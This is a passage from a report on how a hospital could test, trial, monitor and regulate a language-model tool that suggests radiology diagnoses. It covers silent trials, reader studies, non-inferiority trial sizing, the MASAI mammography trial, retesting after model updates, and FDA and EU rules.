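The hospital should also agree on severity categories before seeing any results. The raters in Farajiamiri and colleagues' study hardly agreed on severity, and they had no specific clinical situation to judge. The hospital's raters could assume that the radiologist copies the tool's list into her report and that the treating doctor follows it.

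| Severity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could plausibly cause death, lasting harm, an unnecessary operation or a dangerous delay | The list gives only benign causes for an adrenal metastasis |
| Moderate | Could cause an extra test or a short delay, but no lasting harm | The list puts metastasis first for a benign adenoma, and the patient has another scan |
| Minor | Would probably not change the patient's care | The list names the wrong type of harmless cyst |

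The raters should practice on about 50 cases that are not part of the test, compare their ratings and rewrite any definition they interpret differently. If they still disagree about which errors are serious, a precise error rate would be meaningless.

A small study of chest X-ray reports shows why local testing is worthwhile. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored their system's reports with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of actual findings that the system reports. F1 was 0.483 on the benchmark, 0.202 on a public set from other hospitals and 0.071 on 22 local examinations. The last figure is very imprecise because the local set is so small, and F1 also depends on which findings are common in each set. Still, a fall this large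 would be a reason to investigate before any radiologist used the system.

A retrospective test uses findings that the radiologist wrote with her own diagnosis in mind. Questions based on image captions have the same main weakness. The test also doesn't measure how often she overlooks something.

### A silent trial

The suggestions stay hidden from the treating team, as in Northwestern's silent trial. The software captures the findings as the radiologist dictates them, even when sentences are half-finished or the history is missing. The department can see how often the tool returns no suggestion, whether its suggestions arrive before the radiologist has finished the report, and whether the software ever sends it the wrong patient's text.

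A hospital that performs 10,000 scans a year would take about five weeks to collect 1,000 consecutive scans. With a 2% error rate, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points, so the sample could reveal a large rise in the error rate since the retrospective test but not a small one. Reviewers can make a provisional judgment of each case within days and revise it six months later, when more is known about the patient.

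The department needs to set stopping rules before the trial starts, because bad results are easy to explain away afterward. One rule could be to pause if reviewers find 18 or more serious errors in the first 500 cases. This would happen about 1.3% of the time if the true rate of serious errors is 2%, and about 71% of the time if it is 4%. A second rule could be to pause after any case in which the software mixed up two patients, since even one such error shows a fault in the connection.

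The plan should also state what happens if the tool suggests a dangerous diagnosis that the radiologist seems to have missed. A designated radiologist could check such cases the same day and call the treating doctor when necessary. The trial would then no longer be completely silent, but it would be hard to defend leaving a patient at risk to keep it silent.

Since nobody acts on the suggestions, a silent trial can't show whether radiologists would catch the tool's errors.

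### A reader study with wrong suggestions

A reader study that contains only correct suggestions will make almost any tool look helpful. The department should include wrong ones, preferably real errors from the earlier tests, because invented errors may be easier to spot.

For example, 20 radiologists and residents could each interpret 120 cases, half with the tool and half without, then reread them four weeks later with the halves swapped. The tool's list would be wrong in 30 cases, and the readers would not know how many or which. The study would then produce 600 readings with a wrong suggestion (20 readers × 30 cases) and 600 readings of the same cases without the tool.

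The comparison between those two sets matters most. If readers report the tool's wrong diagnosis in 25% of the aided readings and make the same mistake in 10% of the unaided ones, the tool has raised the rate of that error by 15 percentage points. The researchers should make the same comparison for the 90 cases with correct suggestions, to see how many errors the tool prevents. They should also report results separately for residents, who followed wrong advice more often in earlier studies. The analysis has to allow for differences between readers and between cases, because 600 readings by 20 people carry less information than 600 independent ones.

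A reader study can overestimate or underestimate the danger. Readers who know they are being studied may take more care than they would at the end of a long shift. They also see wrong suggestions in a quarter of cases, which may keep them alert. In practice, serious errors would be much rarer, and a radiologist may stop checking after 50 good suggestions in a row.

### How uncaught errors add up over a year

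The earlier tests give an estimate of how often the tool makes a serious error, and the reader study shows how often readers fail to catch one. Multiplying the two by the number of scans gives the number of serious errors that reach a signed report. For 10,000 scans a year:

| Serious errors in the tool's suggestions | Readers miss 10% of them | Readers miss 25% | Readers miss 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
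| 1% of scans | 10 a year | 25 a year | 50 a year |
| 2% of scans | 20 a year | 50 a year | 100 a year |
| 5% of scans | 50 a year | 125 a year | 250 a year |

If the tool makes a serious error on 2% of scans and readers miss a quarter of those errors, about one serious error a week would go undetected.

Radiologists would have made some of these 50 errors anyway. Suppose that without the tool they would have made the same mistake on 10% of the 200 scans with a serious wrong suggestion. That is 20 errors, so the tool adds 30. Suppose also that radiologists working alone would make a serious error on 147 (1.5%) of the other 9,800 scans. If the tool's suggestions prevent a third of those errors, the department ends the year with 19 fewer serious errors than it would have without the tool (49 prevented minus 30 added). If they prevent only a tenth, or about 15, the department ends with about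 15 more.

A tool's safety depends on how much it helps when it is right and how often it is wrong. A reader study gives a rough estimate of both, but a department can only measure them by comparing real work with and without the tool.

### A randomized comparison in live use

When a department compares this year's reports with last year's, new staff or a different mix of patients can explain any change. The department could largely avoid this problem by randomly deciding, for each radiologist's shift, whether the tool is on or off. Each radiologist would then work under both conditions, so one unusually careful person could not account for the result.

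The main outcome should be serious errors in the signed reports, judged after six months by reviewers who don't know which reports involved the tool. Since the tool's main benefit may be speed, the department might accept it if it is no worse than current practice. A trial designed to test whether it is no worse is called a non-inferiority trial. The department has to choose a margin in advance, the largest increase in errors it would tolerate. The tool passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

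If 2% of reports now contain a serious error and the margin is half a percentage point, the number of reports needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / margin² = 7.85 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 12,300

This gives an 80% chance of passing if the tool doesn't change the error rate. In a department that reads 10,000 scans a year, a margin of half a percentage point would allow up to 50 more serious errors a year. A department that wouldn't accept 50 would need a smaller margin and therefore more patients.

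This department would need about two and a half years to collect two groups of 12,300 reports. Errors also tend to cluster within shifts, because a tired radiologist may make several mistakes in a row. If a shift produces 25 reports and 2% of the variation in errors comes from differences between shifts, the trial needs 1.48 times as many reports (1 + 24 × 0.02), or about 36,400 in total. Four similar hospitals could together collect these in about 11 months.

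Nobody can review 36,400 reports in depth, so the researchers could use pathology results, repeat scans and readmissions to find reports that may contain an error, and add a random sample of the rest. They would have to apply the same rules to both groups. An independent committee should look at the results partway through and stop the trial if the tool is clearly doing harm. The committee needs a stricter threshold for these early checks, because each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

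### MASAI as a yardstick

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI is an example of strong evidence for AI in radiology, although it did not test a language model. Its software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to Lund University, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in the trial the score determined whether one or two would read it.

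*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI software or to standard reading by two radiologists between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

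| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The margin allowed an increase of up to 20%, so the software passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That claim is too strong, because the interval includes an increase of 18% and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). The trial does show that a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, summarizes earlier analyses that found 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected at screening.

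MASAI is more convincing than the studies of language models described so far, mostly because of its design. Randomization made the two groups comparable. The main outcome was cancer that became apparent later, so it didn't depend on reviewers spotting an error in a report. The trial was also large enough to measure this outcome, which occurs in fewer than two women in 1,000.

The invented department's margin, an increase from 2% to 2.5%, is a relative increase of 25%, which is looser than the 20% margin in MASAI. Using a 20% margin would raise the number of reports needed from 12,300 to about 19,200 per group, before any allowance for shifts.

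The trial took nearly five years from the first enrollment to publication of the main result. A supplier might replace a language model several times in that period.

### Monitoring, and retesting after every update

After launch, the department should keep reviewing a random sample of cases, because complaints will mainly cover errors that somebody noticed. It should also track how often the tool fails to answer, how often radiologists adopt its first suggestion, and whether the mix of patients has changed.

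Random review is slow to detect rare errors. Suppose the department reviews 100 cases a month and applies the earlier rule of pausing after 18 serious errors in 500 cases. If the tool's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the 500 reviews take five months, and there is still a 29% chance that the rule misses the change. In those five months, radiologists would use the tool on about 4,200 scans, and it would make about 167 serious errors. If radiologists miss a quarter of those, about 42 would reach signed reports.

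Retesting before an update goes live avoids much of this delay. The department already has 3,000 past cases with agreed diagnoses, so it can run the new version on all of them within hours. Reviewers need to examine only the cases whose suggestions changed. If the old version made 60 serious errors and the new one makes 58, the new version may have corrected 27 and introduced 25, and the radiologists should read those 25 before they decide whether to install it. The cases must stay private, and the department should add recent ones regularly so that the set reflects its current patients and scanners.

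An update doesn't always help. GPT-5.2 scored no better than GPT-5 in Farajiamiri and colleagues' test without reference material.

The amount of retesting should depend on the change. A new reference source requires at least a rerun of the 3,000 cases. A new underlying model also justifies a short silent trial. If the new version explains its suggestions differently, the department should repeat a small reader study, because readers in the Seoul study accepted more wrong suggestions when the explanations were better. The hospital should keep the previous version available in case it has to switch back.

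A supplier may also change a cloud model without telling anyone. Innolitics describes a proposal to run a fixed test every night and compare the results. A hospital could do this with 50 cases, which is too few to estimate the rate of serious errors but enough to show whether many answers have changed.

Monitoring how radiologists use a system can be harder than monitoring the software itself. In Bonn, the works council agreed to the system on the condition that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor employees. This condition protects staff, but it could prevent a hospital from noticing that some radiologists accept every suggestion. A hospital might address both concerns by reporting acceptance rates only for the whole department.

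### What American rules require

In the United States, the invented tool could reach the market without passing any of these tests. The FDA does not regulate decision-support software as a device if it meets the four criteria described at the start of this report. Software that produces a prioritized list of possible diagnoses from a radiologist's written findings can meet them. Software that gives a single diagnosis fails one criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

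Software can lose its exemption when it informs urgent decisions. Another criterion for exemption is that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA holds that they are unlikely to have time to do so when a decision is time-critical. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing, gives the example of software that uses a radiologist's reported findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient, which is a device even though it never analyzes an image. The hypothetical tool might therefore be exempt for the adrenal nodule but regulated if doctors used it to decide on immediate treatment for a suspected clot in the lungs.

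At the same briefing, an official said that a language model can meet the criterion on independent review if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency does not recommend a specific way to test this. A list of links would be weak evidence that a model meets the criterion, because about half of the average model's correct answers in the retrieval audit came with text judged irrelevant. A reader study is more informative because it measures whether radiologists can use the explanation to reject a wrong suggestion.

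The guidance also recommends that suppliers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. The output should identify missing or unexpected inputs. A hospital should ask for all this even when no regulator has checked the software.

The FDA's rules for generative AI devices, which produce new text or images, are still unsettled. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper and invited comments until October 19. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency thinks these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for conventional testing. In its announcement, the FDA suggested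 evaluating them somewhat like doctors, with benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation".

According to Innolitics, that confirmation could take five forms, from least to most rigorous: a retrospective evaluation, a silent trial, sessions with actors playing patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. Riskier products would need more evidence, and some products would not need a prospective study.

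MedTech Dive, citing a government spokesperson, reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. But Innolitics says the agency cleared a language-model function from the company UpDoc in December 2025. The two may define generative AI differently, since Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

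### European law and professional guidance

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for text-only software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least a class IIa device, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organization called a notified body must assess these devices before they are sold. The invented tool would generally need this assessment in Germany even if it needed none in the United States.

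The EU's AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and design the product for human oversight. The hospital, as the "deployer", must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone them by a year, so a hospital should check which date applies before signing a contract.

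Nowak and colleagues report that Bonn's compliance department classified the hospital as a deployer. However, if a hospital adapts a general chatbot for diagnosis, the Act can treat it as the system's provider because it has changed the system's purpose. A provider has the much heavier duties of a manufacturer.

The American College of Radiology offers voluntary guidance through its ARCH-AI recognition program. Participating departments set up a group to oversee AI, keep an inventory of their AI products, review products before choosing them, train users and monitor performance. They can also compare results through the College's Assess-AI registry. The program describes good management but does not set a maximum error rate, so each department has to choose its own.

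### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should include in a paper. Several cover AI in medicine, and a hospital can use them to assess a supplier's study or plan its own.

| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Accuracy of language models | Model version, dates of use, exact prompts, handling of randomness, whether the test data could have been in the training data |
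| TRIPOD-LLM | Development and evaluation of language models | Data sources, the intended task, how people judged the output |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of AI | How researchers selected cases, the reference standard, performance in different groups |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with patients | Who used the system, how they learned to use it, safety problems, changes during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trials | Version, handling of missing or poor inputs, how users worked with the output, analysis of errors |

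SPIRIT-AI covers the plan that researchers write before a randomized trial begins. Publishing this plan makes it harder for them to change the main outcome or the margin after seeing the results.

A study can follow every checklist item and still be weak. If a paper openly reports a test of 20 easy cases with no reference standard, readers can see that they shouldn't rely on it. The checklists are most useful to a hospital for noticing missing information. If a supplier can't name the model version it tested, the hospital can't tell whether the results apply to the version on sale.

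### The case for lighter evidence, and the case against

Few departments could do all of this for every product, and for some tasks they shouldn't have to. When a tool corrects grammar, the radiologist still has the original text and can compare the two versions in seconds. In Bonn, users reported no critical errors for six of the ten tasks. A written purpose, a few hundred local cases and continued spot checks may be enough for such a tool. The local test still matters, because a correction that deletes "no" from "no sign of cancer" reverses the report's meaning.

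Staff shortages also strengthen the case for deploying quickly, because delay can harm patients who are waiting weeks for a report. The MASAI researchers cite the shortage of health professionals as a reason to consider AI in screening. But a tool whose safety depends on a radiologist's checks is most dangerous when the radiologist has no time for them. The FDA notes that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. A short-staffed department may therefore need a reader study under realistic time pressure more than a well-staffed one does.

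The hardest objection to answer is that models change quickly. A two-year trial may produce an excellent estimate for a model that is no longer sold. Innolitics therefore argues that regulators should require less evidence before launch and more monitoring afterward. It has an interest in the outcome because it helps companies get such products cleared, but the argument is reasonable, and the FDA's discussion paper raises the same possibility. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the attention to monitoring because current standards are looser than they should be.

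Monitoring can't replace the earlier tests for a tool that suggests diagnoses. In the example above, a doubling of serious errors could take five months to detect, and by then about 42 wrong suggestions would have reached signed reports. The department should complete the retrospective test, the silent trial and the reader study before any live use of the invented tool. Together they would take months, and the department can reuse most of the material when the model changes.

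The randomized comparison is harder to insist on, but it doesn't have to delay the launch. Departments rarely give a new product to everyone on the same day. If a department randomly chooses which radiologists start first, those still waiting provide a fair comparison at little extra cost. One department's rollout would be too small to establish whether serious errors have increased by half a percentage point, but several hospitals using the same version and definitions could pool their results and get much closer to an answer.
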